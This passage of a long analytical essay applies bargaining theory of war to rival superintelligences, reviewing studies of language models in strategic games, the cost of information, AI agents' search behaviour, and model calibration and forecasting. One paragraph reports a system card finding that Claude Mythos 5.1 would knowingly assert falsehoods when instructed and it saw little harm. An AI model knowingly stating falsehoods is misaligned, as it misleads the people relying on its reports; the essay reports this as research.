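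AI systems trained on much of the same human writing might recognise the same focal points. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including one in which two players each demand a share of a prize. When models played each other, their average demands were between 0.32 and 0.51 of the prize. At those averages, fights would be rare, but two models that each asked for 0.4 would leave a fifth of the prize unclaimed. Most models also took few risks in games such as Chicken. Their cooperation rates in other games varied far more, from 1.5% to 71.5% of choices, and did not predict how much they demanded.

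Others could exploit this moderation, since a rival that knows they usually ask for 0.4 or less should demand 0.6. If every developer trained its systems to do this, the moderate demands would disappear. The experiments also used small games with nothing real at stake, and *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models can make collective outcomes worse when resources are scarce.

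Identical systems have the opposite difficulty. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other once, without communicating. They told each copy that its counterpart was running the same model. On their scale, 1 is the best possible joint result, −1 is the worst, and 0 is the result of the worst symmetric equilibrium. Copies did well when they needed to choose the same action, but several small open models scored below −0.5 when they needed to choose different ones, because the copies tended to make the same choice. Most small models scored near zero in Chicken.

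The two larger commercial models in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well at both kinds of game. It is unclear how they broke the tie, but a shared convention, such as giving Player 1 the better share, would be enough. Copies of one model can follow such a convention because neither minds which player it is. Rivals from different developers would each prefer a convention that favoured their own side.

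## A state that must pay to learn its rival's resolve

A side that does not know what its rival would accept can try to find out before it makes a demand. But spies, satellites and test offers all use resources, and a rational side gathers information only when it is worth the resources. When it isn't, the side will sometimes fight a war that it could have avoided by gathering the information.

### What an answer is worth

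In the earlier gamble, B's cost of fighting was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. A's best demand was 0.9 of the stake, which brought it 0.65 on average and led to war half the time. If A knew B's cost, it would demand 0.9 from a high-cost B and 0.6 from a low-cost B. Either would accept, and A would get 0.75 on average. Knowing B's cost is therefore worth 0.10 to A. If learning it costs more than that, A does better to remain uncertain and accept a one-half chance of war.

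This course also minimizes the two sides' combined losses. A and a low-cost B each lose 0.1 in a war, and war happens half the time, so their combined loss averages 0.1. That is less than the 0.12 it would cost to prevent war with spies.

Learning B's cost is worth most to A when A's two demands have the same expected payoff. If 40% of rivals had high costs, A would expect 0.6 from either demand, and learning B's cost would be worth 0.12. If 90% had high costs, it would be worth only 0.02, because A would demand 0.9 anyway and would seldom be wrong.

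As before, A has no misperception in any of these cases. But the definition of misperception covers only what a side concludes from its evidence, not how much evidence it gathers. If A refused to pay 0.02 for an answer worth 0.10, it would be making a mistake that might lead it to war, even though all its beliefs were well supported. The third step of the argument about superintelligences has the same limit, since a system could draw all the right conclusions from its evidence and still gather too little.

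### Buying part of an answer

A can usually buy a partial answer, such as a report that is right most of the time. Economists call it rational inattention when someone chooses to stay partly ignorant because more information costs more than it is worth. The theory began with the economist Christopher Sims. In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), he assumed that what people observe can affect their actions only through a channel that carries a limited amount of information.

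Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), worked out what this implies for somebody choosing among a few options. They measure information by how much it reduces uncertainty, in a unit called the nat. Settling a yes-or-no question with even odds takes about 0.69 nats. The cost of studying a situation is then roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the study takes. The decision maker may ask about anything, in any detail, and pays a price κ per nat. The best strategy turns out to choose option i with probability

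P(i) = p_i · e^(v_i/κ) / (p_1 · e^(v_1/κ) + … + p_N · e^(v_N/κ))

Here v_i is the true payoff of option i in the situation at hand, and p_i is how often the decision maker picks option i, averaged over all the situations that might arise. If information is free, the decision maker picks the best option every time. As κ grows, the choice depends less on the true payoffs and more on prior beliefs.

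Suppose that A pays 0.2 per nat to study B's cost. Settling the question completely would take 0.69 nats and cost 0.14, more than the 0.10 it would bring. A buys a partial answer instead:

1. Demanding 0.9 instead of 0.6 gains A 0.3 if B's cost is high and loses it 0.2 if B's cost is low.
2. Dividing by the price gives 1.5 and −1. A high cost therefore multiplies the odds that A makes the bold demand by e^1.5, or 4.48, and a low cost multiplies them by e^(−1), or 0.37.
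3. The overall frequency of the bold demand has to equal its average over the two cases. This is true only when A makes it 64.7% of the time, which is odds of 1.84 to 1.
4. Multiplying those odds by 4.48 and by 0.37 gives probabilities of 89% when B's cost is high and 40% when it is low.

So A makes the risky demand of 89% of rivals with high war costs, who accept it, and 40% of rivals with low costs, who fight. Half of all rivals have low costs, so war occurs about 20% of the time. A acquires only 0.14 nats of information, and its average payoff is 0.665 after subtracting 0.028 for that information. When A makes the risky demand, it believes with 69% probability that B's costs are high, and it is right 69% of the time. Its beliefs are therefore calibrated, even though some of its demands lead to war.

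The effect of the price depends on what A believed at the start. This table gives the risk of war for two mixtures of rivals.

| Price per nat | War if 50% of rivals have high costs | War if 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never |
| 0.05 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 50% | never |

With the 50% mixture, raising the cost of information always makes war more likely. With the 30% mixture, an uninformed A makes the safe demand of 0.6 and there is no war. When information has a moderate cost, A chooses to look, and a hint that B might be weak leads it to demand 0.9. Some of those hints are wrong, and a strong B fights rather than accept. Fey finds a related effect in another model, in which new information reduces a state's uncertainty but also changes what it expects from a war and therefore what it demands, so rational learning can raise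 the risk of fighting.

### States that manufacture their own secrets

B happened to know its cost when A did not, but governments also create secrets. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, modeled two states that start with no private information. Each decides how much to invest in its military, and then they bargain. The states have reasons to keep each other guessing about their arms, even though this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori offer this as an explanation of why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

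A simpler example of the same kind, in which only one side can arm, shows why guessing is unavoidable. Suppose B can secretly build a weapon, which lowers its payoff by 0.2. B would win a war with probability 3/4 if armed and 1/4 if unarmed. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, so an armed B accepts offers of 0.65 or more and an unarmed B accepts offers of 0.15 or more.

- If A were sure that B was armed, it would offer 0.65. B could then skip the weapon, keep the offer and save 0.2.
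- If A were sure that B was unarmed, it would offer 0.15. B would then do better to build the weapon, refuse, and fight for a net 0.45.

No predictable choice by B is stable, so in equilibrium B arms with probability 5/7 and A makes the low offer 40% of the time. They fight when B is armed and A's offer is low, which happens 2/7 of the time, or about 29%. Neither side had private information when the game began. A knows the 5/7 probability exactly, but further thought can't tell it whether B has armed, because B chooses at random. Fearon's first cause covers the war, since B knows whether it armed and A doesn't when they bargain, but B's own strategy created this private information.

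If B had to arm in the open, A would see the weapon and offer 0.65, and there would be no war. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion about a state whose arming would shift the balance of power. If its rival can see everything, the threat of preventive war deters the arming and keeps the peace. If arming can escape notice, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence. The more effective such attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that were not arming, presumably because the threat has already deterred most of the states that would have armed. Peace talks do not always help either. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) argues that when an institution makes disputes less likely to end in war, starting one becomes less dangerous. States may then arm more, which can undo the benefit.

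A state may also be unsure of its own strength. In *Learning When to Fight* (2026), by Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, the side that receives an offer can pay to learn, in secret, how well it would do in a war. The paper cites Russia's 1999 Zapad exercises, held partly to judge how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be, and the private efforts of American governments to estimate the domestic costs of the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

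Gibilisco and colleagues' model extends another case from Fearon's theory, in which B's cost of war was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4 and only B knew it. In that case, A demanded 0.65 and B fought 37.5% of the time. In the extended model, B doesn't know its cost either unless it pays to find out. If B never looks, it expects war to be worth 0.3, so A demands 0.7, B accepts, and there is peace. But that demand leaves B indifferent between accepting and fighting, which is when knowing its true cost would help B most. By the model's formula, that knowledge is worth 0.05 to B.

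- If looking costs more than 0.05, B doesn't look, and they never fight.
- If it costs less than about 0.028, B always looks, and they fight 37.5% of the time.
- In between, B looks only sometimes, and the risk of war climbs from 37.5% to 40% as the cost approaches 0.05.

War is therefore most likely when looking is just barely worthwhile, and a slightly higher cost of looking would remove the risk completely. A could stop B from looking by promising a smaller demand. If looking cost 0.04, a firm promise to demand only 0.67 would be enough, and A would get 0.67 for certain instead of an average of about 0.57. But once B had decided not to look, A would do better to demand 0.7, and B knows this. Better commitment technology would prevent this war by letting A bind itself to the promise.

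Ignorance can be more dangerous than knowledge when the uncertainty is large compared with the costs of war. A may then make an offer so low that B would accept it only after discovering its own weakness, so a B that never looked rejects it. Gibilisco and colleagues cite Tchaouchev's study of fifteenth-century artillery, which found that early uncertainty about cannons fuelled conflict and that battlefield demonstrations later reduced it.

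### Would a superintelligence have to pay?

These prices might be tiny for a superintelligence, which could read every intercepted message and model every factory. With the 50% mixture, cutting the price from 0.2 to 0.01 reduces the risk of war from 20% to about one in a billion. Larger stakes also reduce the risk because, as Matějka and McKay show, multiplying every payoff by ten is equivalent to dividing the price by ten. At a price of 0.2 and ten times the stakes, war would occur about once in 44,000 crises. Ignorance should therefore cause few wars over the things that matter most, as long as the price really is low.

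Better reasoning makes thinking easier, but it doesn't make new information easier to get. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) illustrates the difference by having Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol forecast the results of AI training runs. The models got a folder of material, a place to run code and up to twenty turns, and then search as well. Claude's forecasts improved a little on one of three kinds of question, and GPT's did not improve. But in a small pilot, showing the models the results of related runs cut their errors by 24% and 44%. Similarly, if A doesn't know what is in a sealed bunker, thinking longer is a poor substitute for seeing inside it.

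Waiting for information can reduce the value of the stake even when the information itself is cheap. If the whole stake loses 1% of its value each day that the crisis lasts, A should wait at most 14 days for a complete answer, however little the spies charge. A hard deadline works in the same way. Matějka and McKay note that a decision maker with a fixed capacity for information behaves as though it faced a price. An A that could learn only 0.14 nats about B before it had to act would fight 20% of the time, just as if it had paid 0.2 per nat. Faster thinking would not help if the evidence depended on an inspector's journey or the movements of a submarine. If both sides decided faster but evidence arrived no sooner, the crisis might even be shorter, leaving less time to gather evidence.

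The rival can also make its resolve harder to learn. With the 30% mixture, A demands 0.6 if it doesn't know B's costs, which leaves a high-cost B with 0.4. If A learned that B had high costs, B would be left with 0.1. A high-cost B would therefore pay up to 0.3 to stay hidden, while A would pay at most 0.09 to look, because there is only a 30% chance that B has high costs. If both states became superintelligent, surveillance and concealment would both improve, and it is not clear which would improve more. In this example, complete concealment leads to peace, because A makes the cautious demand when it doesn't know B's costs.

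A might get around this without spying by promising slightly gentler terms to any rival that proved its costs of fighting were low, since A could then infer that rivals offering no proof had higher costs. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) points out that soldiers and leaders have often found easy and credible ways to show what their forces can do. Yet strong and weak states alike may prefer to conceal this.

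A superintelligence may also have better uses for its attention than studying a rival. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) interprets the price of information as the value of a manager's attention for other tasks. A more capable system gets more done with each hour of computing, so spending an hour on a rival means giving up more work. If the value of its time rose as fast as its skill at gathering evidence, the price of a nat of information would not fall. This matters little for a war over most of the world's resources, since hardly any other task could be worth as much. It matters more for systems with thousands of small disputes, each too minor to deserve much study, because some of those disputes would end in fights.

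### How AI agents spend on information

This assumes that a system gathers the right amount of information. Current AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as searching, often do not. In *Frontier Financial Judgement* (2026), agents judged whether a piece of news might move a company's stock. Claude Opus 4.8 made 206 searches over 82 cases and GPT-5.4 made 2,041, with almost the same accuracy. GPT-5.4 mini made 2,115, more than twice as many as GPT-5.5, and scored 17 points lower.

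Some AI agents keep searching for information after concluding that the search is useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions using a search tool that the researchers could secretly break. The agents recognised useless results 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching until they ran out of turns. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped to answer in only one of 284 cases. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it was right in 114 of the 284 cases. Stating a price for each search helped only in part. The smaller models still searched until they ran out of turns, while Claude Haiku 4.5 instead answered almost every question regardless of the evidence. Only Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, showed some tendency to stop on its own when its searches no longer produced evidence.

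The agents drew the right conclusion from their evidence and then bought more evidence. They failed in action more than in belief, so the failure fits the gap in the argument's third step. In a crisis, the same habit would use up time that a rival might use to arm.

The reasoning itself seems to be within reach of even small models. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The model can guess, or it can first check a box, which shrinks the prize to a known fraction of its value. It should guess once its best guess is more likely to be right than that fraction. If each check leaves 90% of the prize, it should check until it is more than 90% sure, and if each check leaves only 30%, it should guess immediately. Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 23% of games when it wasn't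 told how likely each box was to hold the prize, and in 94% when it was.

Training did not reliably fix this problem. In a second task, the model had to load a data file whose format it could only guess from the file's name. It could test its guess first or run its code right away, and the penalty for each varied. Even after training that rewarded it for succeeding with low penalties, it always tested first, whatever the penalties were. When it was given explicit estimates of how likely each format was, its choices did follow the penalties. A state has no such list of probabilities for its rival's resolve, and an agent that cannot estimate its own uncertainty cannot work out how much an answer would be worth.

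A state also has to use what it learns. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, telling GPT-5 more about its counterpart closed only about a fifth of the gap between its results and the best achievable. With the fullest disclosure, GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini both had nearly perfect beliefs about the counterpart, yet GPT-5 won about five times as much. If A paid 0.05 to learn B's cost and then demanded 0.9 whatever it learned, it would fight as often as if it had not paid, and would be 0.05 worse off.

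## Language models' stated confidence: calibration, scale and training

An agent deciding when to stop searching needs to know how uncertain it still is, and so does a state deciding how much to demand. In the gamble over B's cost of fighting, A demanded 0.9 because it thought half of its possible rivals had high costs. If only 30% did and A still believed it was half, A would make the same demand. That would lead to war 70% of the time and bring A an average of 0.55, whereas demanding 0.6 would have guaranteed it 0.6.

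Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would avoid such mistakes, but researchers have checked many language models' stated probabilities against what turned out to be true.

### How researchers measure calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Similarly, a language model that states its confidence in each answer is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

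| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points too low |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | none |
| 90% | 50 | 36 | 72% | 18 points too high |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.11, and a perfect score is zero. ECE doesn't show the direction of the gaps. On average this model is 76% confident and right 69% of the time, so it is overconfident by 7 points.

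ECE depends on the number of answers and how researchers group them. On 300 questions split into ten equal groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100% would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance alone. Differences of a few hundredths between small tests therefore mean little.

Many researchers prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting the probability it believes. The model in the table scores 0.230. If it changed its three confidence levels to 60%, 70% and 72%, its ECE would fall to zero but its Brier score only to 0.212. The remaining 0.212 reflects uncertainty about which answers are right. A model that attached 69% to every answer would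 also have an ECE of zero, with a Brier score of 0.214, even though its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers can also measure two kinds of confidence. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so researchers can read off the probability it gives each option of a multiple-choice question. Alternatively, they can ask the model to state a percentage. The two can differ because the model generates the stated percentage as text. Companies often withhold their best models' internal probabilities from outsiders, so most recent tests use stated confidence.

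### Before and after post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues read the probabilities that models gave to the options of multiple-choice questions and found that the largest models were well calibrated. Calibration depended on the format of the question and improved when the prompt included a few worked examples.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, however, found that the base model, which had only learned to predict text, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. It became less so after post-training, the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI researchers Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reprint the report's two calibration plots and explain why a base model should be calibrated.

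A base model learns by lowering its loss, which is high when the model gave little probability to the text that came next. Suppose it gives 90% to continuations that turn out to be right 70% of the time. Its average loss on them is 0.76. Lowering the 90% to 70% would cut the loss to 0.61, so training tends to lower it. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that if scaling all of a model's higher probabilities up or down together would reduce its loss, training has not finished. A model flexible enough to make such adjustments should therefore end up nearly calibrated, at least in the sense that its higher probabilities are right on average.

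The same pressure makes base models invent things, and a base model that never made a false statement would have to be miscalibrated. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because it can't work them out from the rest of the text.

Post-training has other goals, such as producing answers that people or automated graders rate highly, and these goals need not reward probabilities that match observed frequencies. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that training on human ratings distorts a model's internal probabilities.

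### Why grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues also blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure would average 0.3 points by guessing and none by admitting doubt, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

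"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining. At a threshold of 90% the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 70% sure would expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points from answering and should decline. At 50% the penalty is 1 point, and the same model should answer.

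A state deciding what to demand faces the same calculation. In the gamble over B's costs, A should demand 0.9 only if it is more than 40% sure that those costs are high. If A guessed no matter how unsure it was, it would demand 0.9 from every rival.

The argument explains bluffed answers better than inflated confidence percentages. A model could guess every time and still accurately report 30% confidence in a guess, and under right-or-wrong grading the reported percentage would not affect its score. Such grading therefore gives developers little reason to improve the percentages.

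Recent models still show the trade-off between answering and abstaining. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, says that on factual questions without access to sources the model declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 did. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net accuracy score was slightly lower. Grading that counted abstentions as wrong answers would have ranked it above Mythos 5. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when its instructions called for it and it saw little harm in doing so. A model's stated confidence therefore doesn't always reflect what it concluded from its evidence, particularly if someone has told it to sound sure.

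The system card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, describes an exercise in which teams of experts used the model to plan biology projects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the card's finding that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". The model overestimated how original small variations on existing work were. This is the evaluators' judgment and not an ECE, but it concerns questions without an answer key, which include most questions about a future war.

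### Does calibration still improve with scale?

*ConfidenceBench* tests the confidence that models state in words. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. Fifty are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when somebody turns over a mug with a hole in it. Fifty are calculations, fifty are about the exact wording of well-known books, and fifty are about practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered every question three times and gave a probability with each answer. One human volunteer also answered, with internet access and one minute per question.

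| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Random guesses, each stated at 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

In each family, the larger model of a generation scored better than the smaller one. Newer models did not always beat older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, scored worst of all. This was because it stated either about 25% or more than 80% confidence in nearly every answer, and its answers above 80% were often wrong. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

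Some of the improvement with size comes from answering more questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. The volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% throughout, but their actual scores were almost the same. The volunteer knew fewer answers but was better at judging which ones were doubtful.

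Calibration can improve just because a model becomes more accurate, and this is clearer in small models. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compares several sizes of models in families such as Qwen2.5 and Gemma3. Expected calibration error fell as the models grew, but the median stated confidence hardly changed with size, staying between 80% and 100% for every model on every test. The larger models were better calibrated because they were right more often, which brought their accuracy closer to their stated confidence.

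This calibration disappears when the questions get harder. Two of the tests were ARC, which consists of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are common misconceptions. The correction for each model divides the log-odds of its confidence by a number called a temperature, chosen to fit the results. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. For Qwen2.5-7B, the temperature was 0.97 on ARC, so its confidence was about right, but 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which turns a stated 95% into 58%. For Gemma3-4B, it was 3.24 on ARC and 57.8 on TruthfulQA, which turns 95% into 51%.

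If frontier models improved only in this way, two superintelligences would have no special protection against overconfidence. Each would answer today's questions almost perfectly, but in a crisis it would still face hard questions about an opponent as capable as itself. The frontier results are better than that. Claude Opus 4.6 spread its stated confidence over the whole range, was right more often when it was more confident, and was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable questions, the best models stated about 25% confidence in their answers and were right more often than that, perhaps because the options contained clues. A question with four options also gives a model that knows nothing a sensible number to fall back on, which an unprecedented war would not.

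GPT-5's score improved when its reasoning effort went from low to standard but not from standard to high, although the difference between the last two was small. Reasoning also makes it less clear what a model's confidence is about. *CALIBER* (2026) separates confidence before thinking, which is about whether the model can solve the question, from confidence afterwards, which is about whether the answer it reached is right. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, it should give 60% before thinking every time. After thinking, it should give a high number on the six correct attempts and a low one on the other four, if it can tell them apart. A general asked about the chance of winning before and after drawing up a plan is also answering two different questions, and the second answer is calibrated only if bad plans leave the general less sure than good ones.

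### Training for calibration

If ordinary training does not reward honest probabilities, developers can add a reward for them. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model that went from stating its wrong answers confidently to expressing uncertainty about them, with no loss of reasoning accuracy. The network already contained evidence of doubt, and the training mostly changed the last layers, which turn that evidence into a stated number.

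Training can improve calibration in forecasting too. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), an open model learned to search for evidence and forecast events by practising on about 2,100 questions. It finished narrowly ahead of every frontier model in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost of running them. Its ECE fell in each setting:

| What the model could use | ECE before training | ECE after training |
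|---|---|---|
| Its own searches | 0.185 | 0.128 |
| The market's current odds as well | 0.099 | 0.065 |
| Neither searches nor odds | 0.170 | 0.103 |

The improvement is consistent, but an error of 0.128 could still prevent a deal between rivals. Suppose A and B have even odds of winning and each overrates its own chance by 12.8 percentage points. Their estimates add up to 1.256. If their combined losses from a war would equal 0.2 of the stake, no deal would be acceptable to both.

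Adjusting a model's probabilities afterwards takes less computing than changing the model itself. Language models often hedge towards 50%, so developers sometimes multiply the log-odds by a constant to move the probabilities further from 50%. With a constant of √3, a forecast of 70% becomes 81%, one of 90% becomes 98%, and 50% stays the same. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that this let an AI system outperform superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, on a test called ForecastBench. The system still did better when the researchers adjusted the superforecasters' probabilities in the same way, using the constant that gave them the best score.

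A year later *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same constant to another system's forecasts and made them slightly worse, raising the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The adjustment harmed consistency more. The probabilities that something will and won't happen should add up to one, and the squared error on such pairs rose from 0.047 to 0.076. Even the error before the adjustment is equivalent to every pair missing by about 22 percentage points. Such a system could produce mutual optimism by itself if one side asked it whether A would win and the other asked whether B would.

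Stretching that is right for one system is therefore wrong for another, and the mistake can rule out a peaceful deal. Suppose A and B each put their own chance of winning at 60%, and war would cost them 0.3 of the stake in total. A deal is possible because their estimates add up to only 0.2 more than one. If both multiply their log-odds by √3, each estimate rises to 67%, the excess grows to 0.34, and no deal is acceptable to both.

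Developers can instead fit the constant to a system's own record. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does this, and also tries a separate correction for each of ForecastBench's nine question sources. It warns that the results may be too optimistic, because the fitting data still included forecasts about the same question at other dates. It also warns that the results do not show how well the correction would work on unseen questions, of which a war with no precedent is the extreme case.

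### Unfamiliar questions

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters. Kalai and colleagues list it among the ordinary causes of false answers. The simplest shift to study is the one caused by the passage of time, since a model's training data includes nothing written after training ended.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tests calibration with 500 questions about the results of scientific papers. On yes-or-no questions, without web search, the three models in the comparison had expected calibration errors of 0.109, 0.215 and 0.401 for papers published before their training ended, and 0.152, 0.221 and 0.448 for later papers. Each model was therefore worse calibrated on the later papers, but by less than 0.05. On other kinds of question, models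 were sometimes better calibrated on the later papers.

The kind of question mattered much more. The model with the highest error on yes-or-no questions had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074 or less on multiple-choice ones. All three models did badly at predicting dates, with errors from 0.25 to 0.50. Unrestricted web search cut the error on yes-or-no questions to 0.15 or less in every case, but a model that searches freely may simply find the published result. When the search had a date cutoff, one model's error on later papers was 0.426, barely better than with no search.

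Forecasts of real events vary in the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who always says 50%. The paper puts superforecasters at 0.15 to 0.20, with an ECE of 0.03 to 0.05, and concludes that models fall short more in judging their uncertainty than in forecasting itself. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), published two months earlier, found better results on 1,367 other events. GPT-5 scored 0.184 with an ECE of 0.042, not much more than the 0.03 that chance alone would produce with one forecast per event. Other strong models had ECEs of 0.05 or less, and weaker ones had between 0.06 and 0.2.

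The two tests used different models, questions and prompts, so neither result refutes the other. A calibration score depends on the questions as well as the model, and a model's calibration on one set of questions only partly carries over to another.

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests are closer than quizzes to the judgments a state makes before a war, because their questions are about events that have not happened yet.

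AI systems have improved quickly in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions as AI bots. In spring 2026 there were 173 bots and 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. On the 99 questions that both groups answered, the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 1.25 points per question, compared with 20 points a year earlier. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

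The latest results, in Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, show an even smaller gap of 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Combining more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 trailed by 12 points.

Both people and bots can enter the Metaculus Cup. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, a bot built by Metaculus finished 37th of 551 in summer 2025, and another came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. By 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes was leading the summer cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, who works with a company that enters bots, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters,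 but now thought that AI systems had come close.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own test. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. It ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgment about one-off events. But the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that the institute says grows less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

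Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is serious. A system that relies on market odds will change its forecasts whenever the market moves, including when traders overreact to news. In one case about the US Federal Reserve, the superforecasters barely changed their estimates and turned out to be right. The results in *Do Your Own Research* are consistent with some dependence on markets, since the model was much better calibrated when it could see the odds. There might be no market to rely on when forecasting a war between two superintelligences.

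These contests rank forecasters by scores that reward both knowledge and calibration. The results show that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people, but they are weaker evidence that events these systems give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The questions also differ from wars in two ways. First, most resolve within months and concern things that usually go on as before. Metaculus even tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, which is good advice on average but least useful when a long peace is about to end. Second, Tesla's deliveries do not depend on forecasters' beliefs about them, whereas a rival may be trying to mislead whoever is estimating its strength.

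### From many questions to one war

Suppose a superintelligence had an excellent calibration record on a million questions, and then gave itself a 70% chance of winning a war. We would know from its record that when it says 70% on similar questions, it is right about 70% of the time, but we could not tell from the record whether the war is a similar question. For example, Qwen2.5-7B was overconfident about misconceptions, which we could not have predicted from its record on school science.

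Fighting the war would not show whether a system's estimate was accurate either. If the true chance of victory were 60%, a single win or loss would hardly distinguish it from 70%. Over 100 similar wars, luck typically moves the share of victories by 4 or 5 points, so it takes at least that many to tell the two numbers apart with any confidence. A system can instead test itself on many kinds of unfamiliar question. Staying calibrated on all of them, including kinds absent from its training, would be some reason to trust its estimates on another kind, but current models don't have such a record.

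Two forecasters can also both be calibrated and still disagree. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that knows nothing about a language can satisfy their calibration condition by giving every text the same probability. Similarly, a weather forecaster who announces the average chance of rain every day is calibrated. A second forecaster who studies satellite images and announces 5% on some days and 95% on others is also calibrated if it rains on 5% of the first group of days and 95% of the second, yet the two disagree almost every day.

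Rivals can disagree like this too. Suppose the outcome of a battle depends on the weather and the terrain, each of which independently favours A half the time and B the other half. A wins 90% of the time when both favour it, 50% when they are split and 10% when both favour B. A's forecaster looks only at the weather, and gives A a 70% chance of winning when it favours A and 30% when it favours B. B's forecaster looks only at the terrain, and gives B 70% when it favours B and 30% when it favours A. Over many battles both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but when the weather favours A and the terrain favours B, each gives its own side a 70% chance.

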